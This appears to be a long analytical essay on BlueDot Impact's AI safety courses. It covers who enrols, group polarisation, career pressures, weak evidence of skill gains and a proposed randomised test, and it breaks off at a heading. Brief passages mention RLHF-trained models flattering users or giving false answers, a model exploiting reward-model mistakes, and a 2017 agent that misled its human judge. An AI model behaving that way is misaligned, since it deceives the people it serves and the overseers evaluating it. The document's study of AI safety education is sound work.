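An organisation that believes many people could die has good reason to want its participants to take the danger seriously. Public health teachers would likewise be disappointed if their students left thinking epidemics hardly mattered. BlueDot also has limited places and takes donors' money to reduce a particular danger, so it reasonably prefers participants who will do something about it. Someone who finishes the course thinking alignment means keeping chatbots polite has misunderstood the subject, whatever they conclude about the risk.

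Jones's description does not distinguish people who misunderstood the argument from people who understood it and found it weak. Informed people disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas nobody seriously disputes that epidemics kill people. If staff count every unconvinced participant as a failure, they will tend to argue more forcefully for concern, even when the participant has found a real gap in the argument.

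Staff could tell the two groups apart by asking unconvinced participants to state the argument in a way its supporters would accept, and then to say which step they doubt. Someone who can do both has learned what an introductory course should teach, even if they never work in the field.

### Who applies and who gets in

Some participants probably agree with the course's central claim before they start reading. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is the account of a Finnish data scientist who took the Cambridge course and stayed unconvinced. She asked friends who worried about AI what they had read before they changed their minds. The most common answer was that they had always thought the issue important and had started reading for that reason. She knew her sample was small, but if her friends are typical, the course often strengthens a belief that people already hold.

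She had asked to join a cohort with at least one other person from industry, but was not placed in one. Few of the hundreds of participants who introduced themselves on Slack had that background, and she suspected the organisers had nobody suitable to offer. She did not blame them. Her objections came from building ordinary systems. When people described a future AI, she wanted to know where its training data would come from and how accurate it would have to be. A cohort without someone like her may never hear those questions.

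BlueDot then chooses among the applicants. Jones's figures for paid advertising in 2024 imply that BlueDot accepted about a third of applicants from its LinkedIn adverts and two-fifths of those from its Twitter adverts. Adverts on Reddit and on Blind, an anonymous forum used mostly by technology workers, produced no accepted participants, but each application from those sites cost so much that there were probably only a few. Jones gives no reasons for the rejections, and there is no sign that BlueDot turned anyone down for their opinions. Even so, a selector who looks for motivation to work on AI safety would accept fewer sceptics.

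Jones also considered admitting only people who were already good at critical thinking, writing and judging research ideas, so that BlueDot could concentrate on teaching them the subject. Such participants might resist pressure to agree with the readings better than most, but he found that few applicants would qualify and that the change would make BlueDot's courses considerably different.

The reading list also influences people who never apply. In a comment on *Why not just send people to BlueDot*, a researcher reports recommending BlueDot's curriculum far more often than the course, and thinks the curriculum has become the default first reading in the field. People who read it alone don't face pressure to agree with a cohort, but they also lack a facilitator to challenge them or point out a missing objection.

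### Jobs, grants and contacts

BlueDot Impact offers more to participants who want to work in the field than to those who are only curious. It launched *AGI Strategy* alongside a $1 million fund and attracted 15 company founders to the course who had each raised at least $1 million before. It invited a handful of them to "incubator weeks", where staff helped them develop ideas and start AI safety companies. In the first two months, it granted $130,000 to projects on insurance against AI risks and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. By late 2026, it was also advertising Rapid Grants and Career Transition Grants on its course pages.

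Participants can feel pressure to agree even when nobody punishes dissent. Someone who hopes for a grant or an introduction may put off raising a basic doubt because they know the facilitator is also looking for promising people. Participants who don't want to work in the field have less to lose by speaking up, but they are more likely to stop attending.

Participants who later look for work in AI safety enter a field with few major funders. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes non-profits that depend heavily on donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest donor it names, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is Transformer's main funder. Many researchers in the field are friends, housemates or partners. The article argues that people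 in such a small community can mistake groupthink for truth and that their ideas get too little scrutiny.

Employers reward some kinds of criticism. Many hiring managers have told BlueDot that newcomers lack critical thinking and the ability to recognise a good research idea. A participant who finds a flaw in a safety technique might therefore impress a future employer. The benefit of arguing that the field exaggerates the danger is less clear, since most organisations that hire from these courses exist because they think the danger is real.

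Career incentives don't explain all of the pressure, because the Finnish data scientist already had a job and still felt it. She noticed that in discussions she played an "AI safety compatible" version of herself, who used the right slang, made relaxed assumptions about what future systems could do and talked about the work as something "we" should do. After meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. Because she was arguing from a position she didn't hold, the discussions changed the views of that version of her but not her real doubts. She also realised that she was afraid of concluding that the risk didn't matter. This is one person's account, but a facilitator watching her would have seen her become more talkative.

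### What discussion does to opinions

People who lean the same way often end up with more extreme views after discussing a question together, which psychologists call group polarisation. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied 63 people from two Colorado cities who discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, groups from mostly liberal Boulder became more liberal, and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. People moved closer to the others in their own group, so the gap between the two cities widened.

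Groups can also move toward an extreme when they have to settle on a number. In *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, Cass Sunstein draws on a jury study he did with David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman. A jury will probably award more in punitive damages than its median member wanted before deliberating, and its award may match or exceed the highest figure any juror had in mind. Sunstein adds that groups of people with extreme tendencies are more likely to shift, and shift further.

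One explanation that Grönlund, Herne and Strandberg describe is that members of a like-minded group reinforce the arguments for the dominant position and rarely challenge them. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* adds that people have little reason to check information that everyone seems to accept. If eight people who already worry about AI each bring a slightly different reason, each could leave with seven more. Something like this may have happened in BlueDot's session on governance in June 2024. Some participants and a facilitator complained that discussions centred on the United States or led people to assume that Russia was a bad actor.

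Some cohorts, like the Colorado groups, are small groups of people who share an outlook. But the Colorado groups discussed political questions on which many people have held views for years. Newcomers to AI safety are learning a technical subject, and their opinions may be easier to move in either direction. A cohort also may not shift as far, because BlueDot gives participants time to write alone and its facilitators can ask what the group has missed.

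In *Samtal om svenskan*, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, a research team in Finland, examined discussions about Swedish, a minority language there. They concluded that discussion rules with a moderator counteract polarisation in like-minded groups. This is the most encouraging result for BlueDot, because it suggests that a cohort can avoid drifting towards an extreme even without a sceptic. But a moderator who keeps order and makes sure everyone is heard has a different job from a BlueDot facilitator, who is an expert on the subject and must share the organisation's mission.

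The best-known experiment in structured discussion, "America in One Room", went much further to prevent one-sidedness. In September 2019, it brought 523 registered voters to Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. According to PolicyEd, the organisers chose the participants at random to represent the country's voters, and also surveyed a control group of 844 people who stayed at home. Everyone in Dallas received briefing materials with arguments for and against the main policies, and met over three days in randomly assigned, moderated groups of 10 to 12. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) reports that experts from both parties had vetted the briefings, and that participants questioned panels of specialists who disagreed with each other. James Fishkin, who led the project, and his colleagues reported that Republicans and Democrats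 ended up closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply.

Like the Dallas event, BlueDot's courses use advance reading and small moderated groups. But people who work in the field choose the readings, participants are self-selected, and cohorts do not question opposing experts. The Dallas result therefore gives little reason to expect that a BlueDot cohort will hear both sides. It does suggest a change any course could make, which is to invite two specialists who disagree about whether advanced AI is likely to escape human control. The Cambridge organisers already ran question-and-answer events with researchers in 2021.

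Grönlund and colleagues note that polarisation is not always a failure of discussion, and that like-minded groups can help people whose interests a mixed group would ignore. Someone whose colleagues laugh at the idea of AI risk may need a sympathetic group to work out their own views. If the readings contain strong evidence of AI risk, a cohort that reads them carefully should become more worried.

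### The case for explaining first

BlueDot's best defence is that a course has to explain the arguments before criticising them, and the Finnish data scientist's account gives this some support. After two books, many articles and the course, she still did not understand why other people found the arguments convincing, and she thought this made it hard to voice or revise her opinions. A conversation in which she could speak frankly might have solved that problem, but more objections would not have.

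Some people in the field also think there are few good criticisms to assign. They argue that the most useful debates start once everyone accepts that serious harm is at least possible, and that a course can do little with a bad objection except report that somebody holds it. This is a fair reason to leave out weak critics, but not to leave out the question of whether serious harm is possible, because participants can learn a great deal by working out why an objection fails.

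Sessions do bring out disagreement. Several of the people BlueDot Impact interviewed during the June 2024 course said they came to hear other perspectives. They liked debating statements in pairs because they had time to think through a position and argue it with someone who disagreed. They also valued facilitators who challenged them. When one participant was repeating what AI companies say, the facilitator asked, "but do you think it's actually true?" In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer praises the discussions for "surfacing disagreements in the field".

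The people BlueDot interviewed also disagreed about the course. Some thought it paid too much attention to present-day harms and so gave a false impression of how serious the larger risks were. The same number thought it paid too much attention to long-term risks, some of which sounded like science fiction. One person found the course too positive about AI, and another found it too negative.

These interviews are good evidence that participants could hold different views and express them to BlueDot's staff. But no dropouts took part, and some of them may have left because they found the course one-sided. Equal numbers of complaints also do not show that the course is balanced, because a reading list can give equal time to present and future harms without including a good argument that the future ones are unlikely.

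### Critics and the organisers' answers

The criticism closest to this course comes from *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post first drafted in December 2022. (In this field, "epistemics" means how well people reason and form beliefs.) It warns that members of a reading group based on AI Safety Fundamentals may defer to the texts or the facilitator and hesitate to think the arguments through. Others may skim the readings, notice that they are confused and still leave believing the conclusions. The post attributes part of this to the organisers' situation: they want to recruit people, many of them are not experts in machine learning, and they have little incentive to check whether an argument is sound as long as it persuades.

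Former participants have described something similar. One thought that much of the course did not add up, but assumed they were missing something because they knew little about AI. In *Thread*, Clifford invited people who had finished the Cambridge course to share their reflections. One person wanted more counter-arguments to the standard case for AI risk and had heard that a Stanford group had added some to its version. Another had hoped to read arguments for and against the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival, but found few, so the course "didn't change my mind much". One of the organisers said the team was working to improve the course, but did not discuss what people had said was missing.

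BlueDot has since required a few texts that dispute ideas popular in the field, though most don't question the field's central claim. In his reply to the Finnish data scientist, Ngo agreed that people in the field had explained the problem badly, especially to those who build machine learning systems, and said this was his main reason for designing the course. He guessed that she was unconvinced largely because she reasoned more rigorously than most people.

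Ngo also corrected a passage she had questioned, which described a 2017 experiment as an example of an AI agent "learning to deceive" the person judging it. He changed his notes to say that the agent had learned behaviour that misled the judge, and added that deliberate deception was probably beyond the AI systems of the time. A participant's doubt made the course more accurate, but she raised it in a public post after the course, so her cohort may not have benefited.

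Critics have made similar complaints about student groups. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* describes someone who attended an introductory fellowship on effective altruism. In the first session, the organisers invited him to criticise the basic arguments and thanked him when he did. But they didn't answer him satisfactorily, and they went on to build on the claims he doubted. The anecdote is second-hand, but it shows how a group can welcome a criticism and then carry on as before. Facilitators can avoid this by writing the objection down and returning to it in each later session that relies on the disputed claim.

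In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former president of Columbia University's group also complains of poor reasoning in student groups, and argues that retreats can be manipulative and that paying organisers may do harm. He relies mainly on what he saw at Columbia. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic paper, looks more broadly at online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It argues that the way the community recruits people and the way it produces knowledge reinforce each other, which would explain why newcomers meet the same assumptions throughout the community. But the paper does not examine what happens in discussion courses.

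Other critics think the courses take the danger too lightly. Some facilitators told Jones in 2024 that the course might not make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough. He agreed and blamed unit 2. The facilitator who doubted that the course's techniques would help with the fundamental problems of alignment had a deeper objection, since a participant could accept everything in the readings, learn to improve RLHF and never ask whether any such method could control a system far more capable than people. Another critic argued that BlueDot mostly prepares people for experimental work on AI companies' safety teams. Some in the field worry that such jobs give people incentives to help build more powerful systems.

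Both these critics and the data scientist want participants to question more of what they read, though the critics might make the course more alarming and the data scientist might make it less so. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* claims that many researchers in AI safety and governance fellowships could not reconstruct the argument for danger without appealing to authority. This is an impression without data, and it concerns people at a later stage than most of BlueDot's participants. If it is even partly right, people can still agree with the argument after the introductory course without understanding it.

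*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* also gives reasons to think people worry too much about this. Someone may do useful work without a personal view on why AI is dangerous, and a programme that keeps reopening the question may leave participants confused and unable to act. This is persuasive for an engineer who joins a team with a well-defined task, but less so for BlueDot, which wants some participants to start organisations and set priorities, because a founder who has taken a belief from others may not notice when the evidence for it changes.

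The post's suggestions would be easy to adopt. Groups can read the texts during the meeting, so that nobody has to pretend to have read them. A facilitator can open by asking someone to summarise the argument, and then check whether participants can make a strong case both for and against it. The post also advises organisers not to hold conversations to persuade people, and to help those who are already motivated find opportunities. BlueDot could then pursue its hopes for the workforce outside the discussion sessions.

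### Whether anyone has measured a change in belief

BlueDot's reviews of its 2024 alignment courses do not compare participants' beliefs about AI risk before and after the course, and no other provider appears to have published such a comparison. Jones judged whether the June 2024 round had improved on the previous one by the number of people accepted, ratings of the readings, attendance, participants' understanding and submitted projects. He could not have told from these whether sceptics had become convinced or convinced people had begun to doubt.

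The remaining evidence is a handful of anecdotes. *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* is a first-person account by a participant who was left "a lot more concerned" than expected. In the second week, the same person found a text on how people could stumble into an AI catastrophe depressing, then felt better after reading an optimistic essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Another participant, after a scenario about the sudden release of a very capable AI, was struck by how inevitable escalation seemed. One person in Clifford's thread became much more motivated to work on AI safety, but could not tell how much of this was due to the course and how much to recent events. People who write publicly about a course are also more likely to have felt strongly about it.

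A provider could measure this fairly easily by asking applicants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then asking again after the last session. It would have to ask people waiting for a later round the same questions, because news about AI can change opinions within weeks. *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* describes a design that could also test the group's influence. The researchers randomly assigned people with permissive or restrictive views on immigration to like-minded groups or to mixed groups with four of each. The mixed groups had eight members, like a typical BlueDot cohort, so staff could copy the design if enough sceptics applied.

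Staff could not tell from the numbers alone whether participants had changed their minds for good reasons. They would also need each participant to write down the best argument against their own view both times, so that someone who did not know which answers came first could judge whether the answers had improved.

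## What end-of-course evaluations show about skills

BlueDot's reviews of its March and June 2024 alignment rounds are the fullest published evidence of what people learn on these courses. Staff recorded attendance, ratings of the readings, exercise answers and project submissions. They also interviewed participants and asked some facilitators for their impressions. Jones wrote the June review mainly to find improvements for the next round, and he calls his judgements of participants' understanding subjective.

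Attendance and ratings measure whether people came and whether they liked the course. Participants also had to show what they knew or could do in the exercises, the projects and one interview question. But Jones does not report using any of these to test whether participants could judge an argument they had never seen, a skill that practice in critique should teach.

### Attendance and projects

The table gives BlueDot's figures for three rounds of the alignment course.

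| Round | Attended the last discussion session | Submitted a project | Submissions judged high-quality | Participants who submitted a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% | not given | at most 17% |
| March 2024 | 74% or 71% | 36% | 42% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 56% | 28% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Of every 100 participants in March 2024, 36 submitted a project, and 42 per cent of 36 is 15. In June, 50 submitted one, and 56 per cent of 50 is 28. The increase in submissions and the improvement in their quality contributed about equally to the rise. The March figure of 15 would have risen to 21 if only the number of submissions had grown, and to 20 if only their quality had improved.

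Jones's attendance figures for March are inconsistent. His June review compares 67 per cent attendance at session 8 with 71 per cent in March, but his March review gave 74 per cent for session 7, the last discussion, and 54 per cent for session 8, which was then the first project meeting. He does not explain the 71 per cent. He suspects that attendance fell in June because the new unit on robustness, unlearning and control made the course a week longer. On any of these figures, at least a quarter of participants missed the last discussion.

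Attendance is poor evidence of skill, because someone can attend every week without getting better at anything. Jones reports that in March 2024 BlueDot gave certificates to people just for attending almost all the discussion sessions, and to people who attended most of them and submitted a project of at least moderate quality. Attendance is more useful for interpreting the other evidence, because most of that evidence comes from people who stayed.

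Projects are better evidence, since judges can examine finished work. But the improvement between the two rounds is hard to interpret because BlueDot changed both the help it gave participants and how it chose judges. In June, participants stayed in the same cohort for their projects, and staff gave them proposal and write-up templates and samples of top projects. The project sessions also focused more on setting goals and checking progress. BlueDot recruited judges through a public advert and tested them on a sample project, instead of relying on staff, facilitators and personal contacts as it had before. The participants may have become more skilled, the templates may have made their work look better, or the new judges may have been more generous.

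In March 2024, BlueDot offered small grants for costs such as computing, with a median award of £200. Jones reports that two of the winning projects and several other high-quality ones had received grants.

The evaluations also don't show what participants could do before the course. A software engineer might have produced the same project beforehand, and a beginner who learned a great deal might have run out of time. Some participants and a facilitator told BlueDot that 20 hours was too short for a substantial project. The half of participants who submitted nothing in June may therefore include skilled people, but BlueDot has no finished work to judge them by.

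### BlueDot's verdict on each skill

In the June review, Jones assesses participants' knowledge and three more general skills. He describes the course's work on skills as okay but not excellent.

| What participants might learn | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of safety techniques | Participants picked it up very well | Interviews, exercise answers, projects and some facilitators' impressions |
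| Critical thinking | Discussions helped somewhat, but not very directly | Facilitators' feedback and interviews |
| Written communication | Slightly better than in March | Projects |
| Research taste (telling good research ideas from bad ones) | From poor to okay for most people | Projects |

The finding about knowledge has the best support because it is based partly on a small test. BlueDot Impact asked interviewees to explain RLHF about eight weeks after they studied it. Most gave an accurate but vague account. They knew that developers start with a model trained on internet text, ask people to judge its answers, and train it to give more of the answers people like. They also knew that this can make the model flatter people or give false answers, because people often prefer a pleasant or plausible answer to a correct one.

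Few could explain how developers use people's judgements to train the model. In the full explanation BlueDot was looking for, people compare answers to the same question, and developers turn the comparisons into scores. They train a separate reward model to predict those scores, then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for changing the main model too much.

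A participant with only a vague understanding of RLHF can follow a conversation about it but would struggle to criticise an experiment on it. For instance, the main model may learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, but a participant who does not know there is a separate reward model cannot ask whether the researchers checked for this.

The evidence on knowledge also has gaps. All the interviewees had finished the learning phase, and BlueDot does not say how many there were. At least one had already studied an earlier version of the curriculum on their own. The comprehension exercises were optional and self-marked, and the course website often lost people's answers. Still, four kinds of evidence support the verdict on knowledge, so it is probably right for people who stayed to the end.

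The evidence on critical thinking is much weaker. Jones defines the skill as the ability to reach reasoned judgements from information, and says he assessed it mainly through facilitators' feedback and interviews. A facilitator sees the same people for several weeks and can notice when someone starts asking better questions. But a participant who was quiet in week 2 and argues confidently in week 7 may just feel more comfortable with the group. The discussion may also improve because struggling participants have left. Facilitators have no untaught group to compare with, and they have an interest in seeing progress.

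The interviews add little evidence about skills. BlueDot held them to follow up on feedback about the discussion sessions, and its published summary describes no task in which interviewees had to judge an argument. Interviewees praised facilitators who challenged them, which shows that they had opportunities to practise but not how well they used them.

Jones suggests that deliberate practice could help a lot. This means working repeatedly on one part of a skill and getting feedback on each attempt. For example, a participant might spend ten minutes every week looking only for missing comparisons in an experiment, while a facilitator points out the ones they overlook.

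Without a measure of critical thinking, BlueDot also cannot tell which activities improve it. After the March round, Jones thought prompts about how to improve a proposal led to more productive discussions than prompts only about why it might fail. He may be right, because people have to find a weakness before they can fix it. But a productive discussion could generate many ideas without making anyone better at noticing weak evidence.

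The evidence on research taste and writing is firmer, because judges scored the projects against set criteria. But the help participants received also affects the projects BlueDot uses to assess them. Jones thinks the proposal template did a good deal to improve research taste, and several participants told BlueDot that filling it in led them to better ideas. Someone who has learned to tell good ideas from bad ones could do so without the template. BlueDot could test this by asking participants to rank five short proposals, some promising and some with a fatal flaw, and comparing their rankings with those of experienced researchers.

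### Surveys by other programmes

BlueDot sent its March 2024 survey to everyone it had accepted, including people who had left early, which is better practice than asking only those who finished. Neither of the two questions that Jones reports was about skills. They covered what people found most valuable and what was not great. Sixty-three per cent of respondents praised the readings and exercises, and 50 per cent praised the group discussions. Jones does not give the number of replies, so it is unclear how many dropouts answered.

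CAIS collected more evidence about skills in ML Safety Scholars, an online programme for undergraduates that it ran in the summer of 2022. Students worked through machine learning, deep learning and AI safety over about ten weeks, and those who completed everything received $4,500. The programme was much more intensive than a BlueDot course, with programming assignments and a final exam, and 78 per cent of graduates spent more than 20 hours a week on it. There were too few teaching assistants to lead small discussion groups, so students talked in breakout rooms without facilitators. Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, thought these discussions did not go well and decided not to hold any more like them.

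All 63 graduates completed an anonymous survey, which CAIS required before it paid the final stipend. Another 41 students had dropped out and did not take part. CAIS asked graduates about their plans, their teaching assistants, their views on the risk of AI catastrophe and how useful they found each part of the programme. Looking back, 44 of the 63 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it less important. Graduates could report this change of opinion without having become any better at judging the arguments.

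The programme's coursework is more informative about skills. According to Woodside, most students did well on the final exam, and their results and written work suggested that they had "some grasp" of machine learning safety. However, a final exam cannot separate what students learned on the course from what they already knew. Students also summarised published papers and named a strength and a significant weakness of each. They liked this task, and some said it made papers less intimidating.

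Naming a weakness is practice in critique, and CAIS could have measured progress by having someone mark early and late versions of these summaries without knowing which were which. The comparison would have been rough, because students moved from general machine learning papers to papers on safety. Staff also suspected 19 students of plagiarising assignments, which would have made the comparison less reliable.

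A more recent seven-week course, at a science and engineering university in Japan, combined lectures with structured group discussions. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), a paper presented at the AAAI conference on AI, describes the course, which had 35 students in its 2024 round. Groups of five or six chose a problem, such as an AI system inventing facts, planned how to test for it and suggested ways to reduce the risk. At the end, 19 students (about 54 per cent) answered a voluntary anonymous survey.

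The university asked five questions on a five-point scale. Three were about whether students had achieved the course's aims in machine learning, the uses of AI, and reasoning about ethics and safety. The other two were about how satisfied they were and how actively they had taken part. On reasoning about ethics and safety, 11 of the 19 chose the highest answer, five the next, one the middle and two the lowest. Two further questions invited comments on what students had learned and what to improve, and ten students answered each.

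Half of each student's grade depended on a final presentation and report, which the teachers marked partly on the risk analysis and the quality of the evidence. Those marks would be better evidence of skill than the survey, but the paper does not use them to measure progress. One group later turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper, which shows what that group could do but not what the average student could. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quiz students before and after the course or have the reports marked blind, and they plan to do both.

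### How dropouts distort a survey

Suppose 100 people start a course, and a perfect test would show that 45 of them became better at criticising a paper. Of the 65 who finish, 40 improved, and of the 35 who drop out, five improved. The organisers send everyone a survey, which people who improved are somewhat more likely to answer. Everyone who responds answers honestly and accurately.

| | Started | Improved | Answered the survey | Improved, among those who answered |
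|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 65 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Dropped out | 35 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 44 | 31 |

The organisers find that 31 of 44 respondents improved and report that the course works for 70 per cent of participants, but the true figure is 45 per cent. Getting every finisher to respond, as CAIS did, would lower the estimate only to 62 per cent (40 of 65 finishers).

Dropouts can also make a course appear to improve when it has not. If ten of the finishers who learned nothing had left earlier, 40 of the remaining 55 finishers would have improved. The share of finishers who improved would rise from 62 to 73 per cent, although the same 45 people in total would have benefited.

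When a provider publishes the numbers, readers can calculate how much the missing people might change the results. In the Japanese course, 16 of 19 respondents felt they had at least partly achieved the aim on ethics and safety reasoning. The figure for the whole class would be 46 per cent if none of the 16 non-respondents felt this, and 91 per cent if all of them did. By the same calculation, between 42 and 82 per cent of everyone who graduated from or dropped out of ML Safety Scholars came to think AI safety more important. Both ranges are too wide to tell whether the course succeeded with half its students or with nearly all of them.

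### Why people misjudge their own learning

Surveys would be unreliable even if everyone answered them. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared how much 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard felt they had learned with how much they had actually learned. The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one group heard a lecture while the other tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. In the second class, on fluids, the groups swapped formats.

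Students in the lecture and group-work classes received the same handouts and solutions. After each class, they rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. Students who worked in groups scored 0.46 standard deviations higher, so the average one did better than about 68 per cent of those who heard the lecture. But they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

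Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that a smooth lecture makes material seem easier than it is, and that beginners know too little to notice what they have missed. Students may also take the effort of solving a problem as a sign that they are learning badly. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively reported learning about half a standard deviation more than those who did not, regardless of the class format. A clear and confident facilitator could raise participants' sense of progress in the same way.

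Participants in BlueDot's courses work hard in pairs, but we can't safely assume that this makes them underrate what they learn. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a later experiment with a similar design, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) studied 146 medical students. The students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test after discussing clinical cases in teams than after hearing a lecture, and this time they also felt they had learned more, by 0.56 standard deviations.

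Among students with better grades from the previous year, teamwork raised test scores by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, but these students felt they had learned almost half a standard deviation more. A provider therefore cannot correct a self-report by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the error can go either way.

Both experiments tested knowledge right after a single class, and neither tested critique. The problem is probably at least as serious for critique, because people who have never learned to look for a missing comparison won't notice when they overlook one. They may finish a course feeling able to assess an AI paper because they now understand its vocabulary.

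Asking people to rate themselves before and after a course does not solve this. The *ARENA 6.0 Impact Report*, on a technical training programme in AI safety, found that participants' average ratings of their own ability, out of ten, rose from 3.7 to 6.1 in interpretability and from 4.2 to 7.0 in evaluating language models. Some participants said they had not known at the start how much there was to learn, so their first ratings were too high and they had improved more than the ratings show. They may be right, but the ratings alone cannot confirm it.

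### Evaluations since 2025

No evaluation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a facilitated AI safety discussion course improves participants' skill at critique. The Japanese survey and the ARENA ratings are self-reports. Judging by their titles, none of BlueDot Impact's blog posts since April 2026 is a review of a course round like those Jones wrote in 2024.

Other kinds of AI safety programme have the same problem. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined what 17 programmes, including BlueDot, had published about their results. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their main claims. The paper focused on careers, but a provider needs the same kind of comparison to show that it has taught a skill.

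### A test that a course could run

A provider could test participants' ability to critique research directly by asking them to criticise short, unfamiliar research reports before and after the course. People waiting for a later round would do the same, which would show how much scores rise without the course. BlueDot starts new courses every month and offers a six-day version, so the comparison group might wait only a week or two.

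The test could work as follows:

1. Staff choose applicants they would accept and draw lots to decide who starts now and who starts in the next round. They announce the lottery on the application form.
2. Before the course begins, everyone in both groups spends an hour on a supervised video call criticising two reports of about two pages each. One report makes AI look more dangerous, and the other makes it look less dangerous.
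3. After the first group's last session, and before the second group starts, everyone criticises two new reports under the same conditions. Half the people in each group get the first pair of reports at the start and the second pair at the end, and the other half get them in the opposite order, in case one pair is easier.
4. Staff remove names and dates and mix up all the answers. Two markers score each one without knowing who wrote it or when.
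5. Staff compare the average improvement in the two groups. They count everyone in the group that the lottery put them in, including people who dropped out.

One report might claim that a new monitoring system catches 95 per cent of a model's harmful actions. The researchers tested it only on examples like those they had used to build it, did not count how many harmless actions it flagged, and concluded that it would work on far more capable models. The other might claim that fears about AI and hacking are exaggerated because a model failed to break into a test network, although the researchers gave it only one attempt and none of the tools a hacker would use.

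Testing participants on reports that lean in opposite directions would help show whether they have learned to examine evidence or have mainly absorbed the course's view of AI. Those who have learned to examine evidence should get better at finding flaws in both reports. The others might improve on the hacking report but miss similar flaws in a report that supports their concerns.

Markers could give one point for finding a real flaw, another for explaining how it weakens the conclusion and a third for suggesting evidence that would settle the matter. They should deduct points for mistaken objections, or participants could score well by listing every possible complaint. With three flaws in each report, the maximum would be 18. If the course group rose from 7 to 10 and the waiting group from 7 to 8, the best estimate of the course's effect would be 2 points. Looking only at the course group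 would give an estimate of 3.

The study would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level, or about 63 in each group to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation. Adjusting for people's first scores would reduce these numbers, but they would increase because members of a cohort share a facilitator.

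BlueDot trains enough people to fill both groups, by its own figures, while a student group could detect only a very large effect. With 175 people in each group, two markers spending five minutes on every critique would need about 230 hours in total. BlueDot has hired judges and given them a scoring system before, and the cost would be small compared with the money it now raises.

Supervision matters because anyone working alone could ask an AI model to write the whole critique, and most of the people BlueDot Impact interviewed in 2024 already used models to explain difficult papers. Staff should also pay people to take the second test, since dropouts have little other reason to return. One reader of the 2026 audit suggests paying rejected applicants $50 to answer a survey about their careers, and a similar amount seems reasonable for an hour's work.

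For fellowships, Thomas-Walters instead proposes comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. This requires no lottery, because applicants just above and below the cut-off probably have similar abilities. The method would suit BlueDot less well, at least under its 2024 system. Jones explains that staff rarely relied on an applicant's total score and preferred to combine several scores by rule, so there was no single cut-off.

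Some readers of the audit thought a lottery would be unfair to the strongest applicants, and the head of one research fellowship argued that his field has too little time to turn good people away. These objections are serious for a programme that accepts a few people once or twice a year, but matter much less for a course where applicants who lose the lottery get the same place two weeks later.

In June 2024, BlueDot ran a smaller comparison within a course, giving detailed feedback on only some project proposals to see whether it improved the projects. With a test of critique skills, BlueDot could also compare different ways of running the same course without making anyone wait to take it. Half the cohorts could retell and classify their case studies as they do now, while the other half argued about what each case is evidence for. If both groups improved equally, BlueDot could keep the version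 that is easier to run.

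## What follow-up surveys show about careers

BlueDot Impact has published more about its graduates' careers than about their skills. Its fullest account covers the alignment course that began in January 2022. BlueDot received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. It judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, staff checked on the same people and found 123 working more or less full-time in the field.

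Dewi Erwan, who had run the course with Jamie Bernardi, wrote the account, which BlueDot Impact dates to 20 May 2024. He credits the course with bringing some people into the field and helping the rest find good jobs sooner. The count alone cannot show how many of them would have entered the field anyway.

### How staff classified people

Staff made the first count from application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. For the later count, they searched each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. In January 2024 they also surveyed alumni about what they had done since the course.

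Searching for every participant is better than relying on a survey alone, because staff can classify people who never reply. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, in 2024 surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds and heard from 72 of them, or 46 per cent. MATS reports that 54 per cent of those who replied had applied for a job and got past the first interviews. Depending on what the other alumni did, the figure for all of them could be from 25 to 79 per cent.

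BlueDot's count also has weaknesses. Erwan does not say how many people answered the survey, how many of the 123 were identified only from a web page, or what counted as AI safety work. BlueDot's staff were judging the results of their own course. They also had more evidence for the second count, since someone may leave a side project off an application form but mention it in two years of blog posts. An outsider applying one written rule to CVs from both years would have avoided both problems.

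Such a rule matters because safety work overlaps with ordinary AI development. MATS quotes three alumni whose jobs it had listed as work on AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. Two of them work at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of training a large model. Readers can decide whether those jobs count as safety work, but they can't do the same for BlueDot's graduates because BlueDot doesn't list their jobs. The title of Erwan's post originally described graduates as "having an impact", and he changed it to "working on AI safety" after a reader objected that the two are different.

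### Thirty-six per cent, or 37

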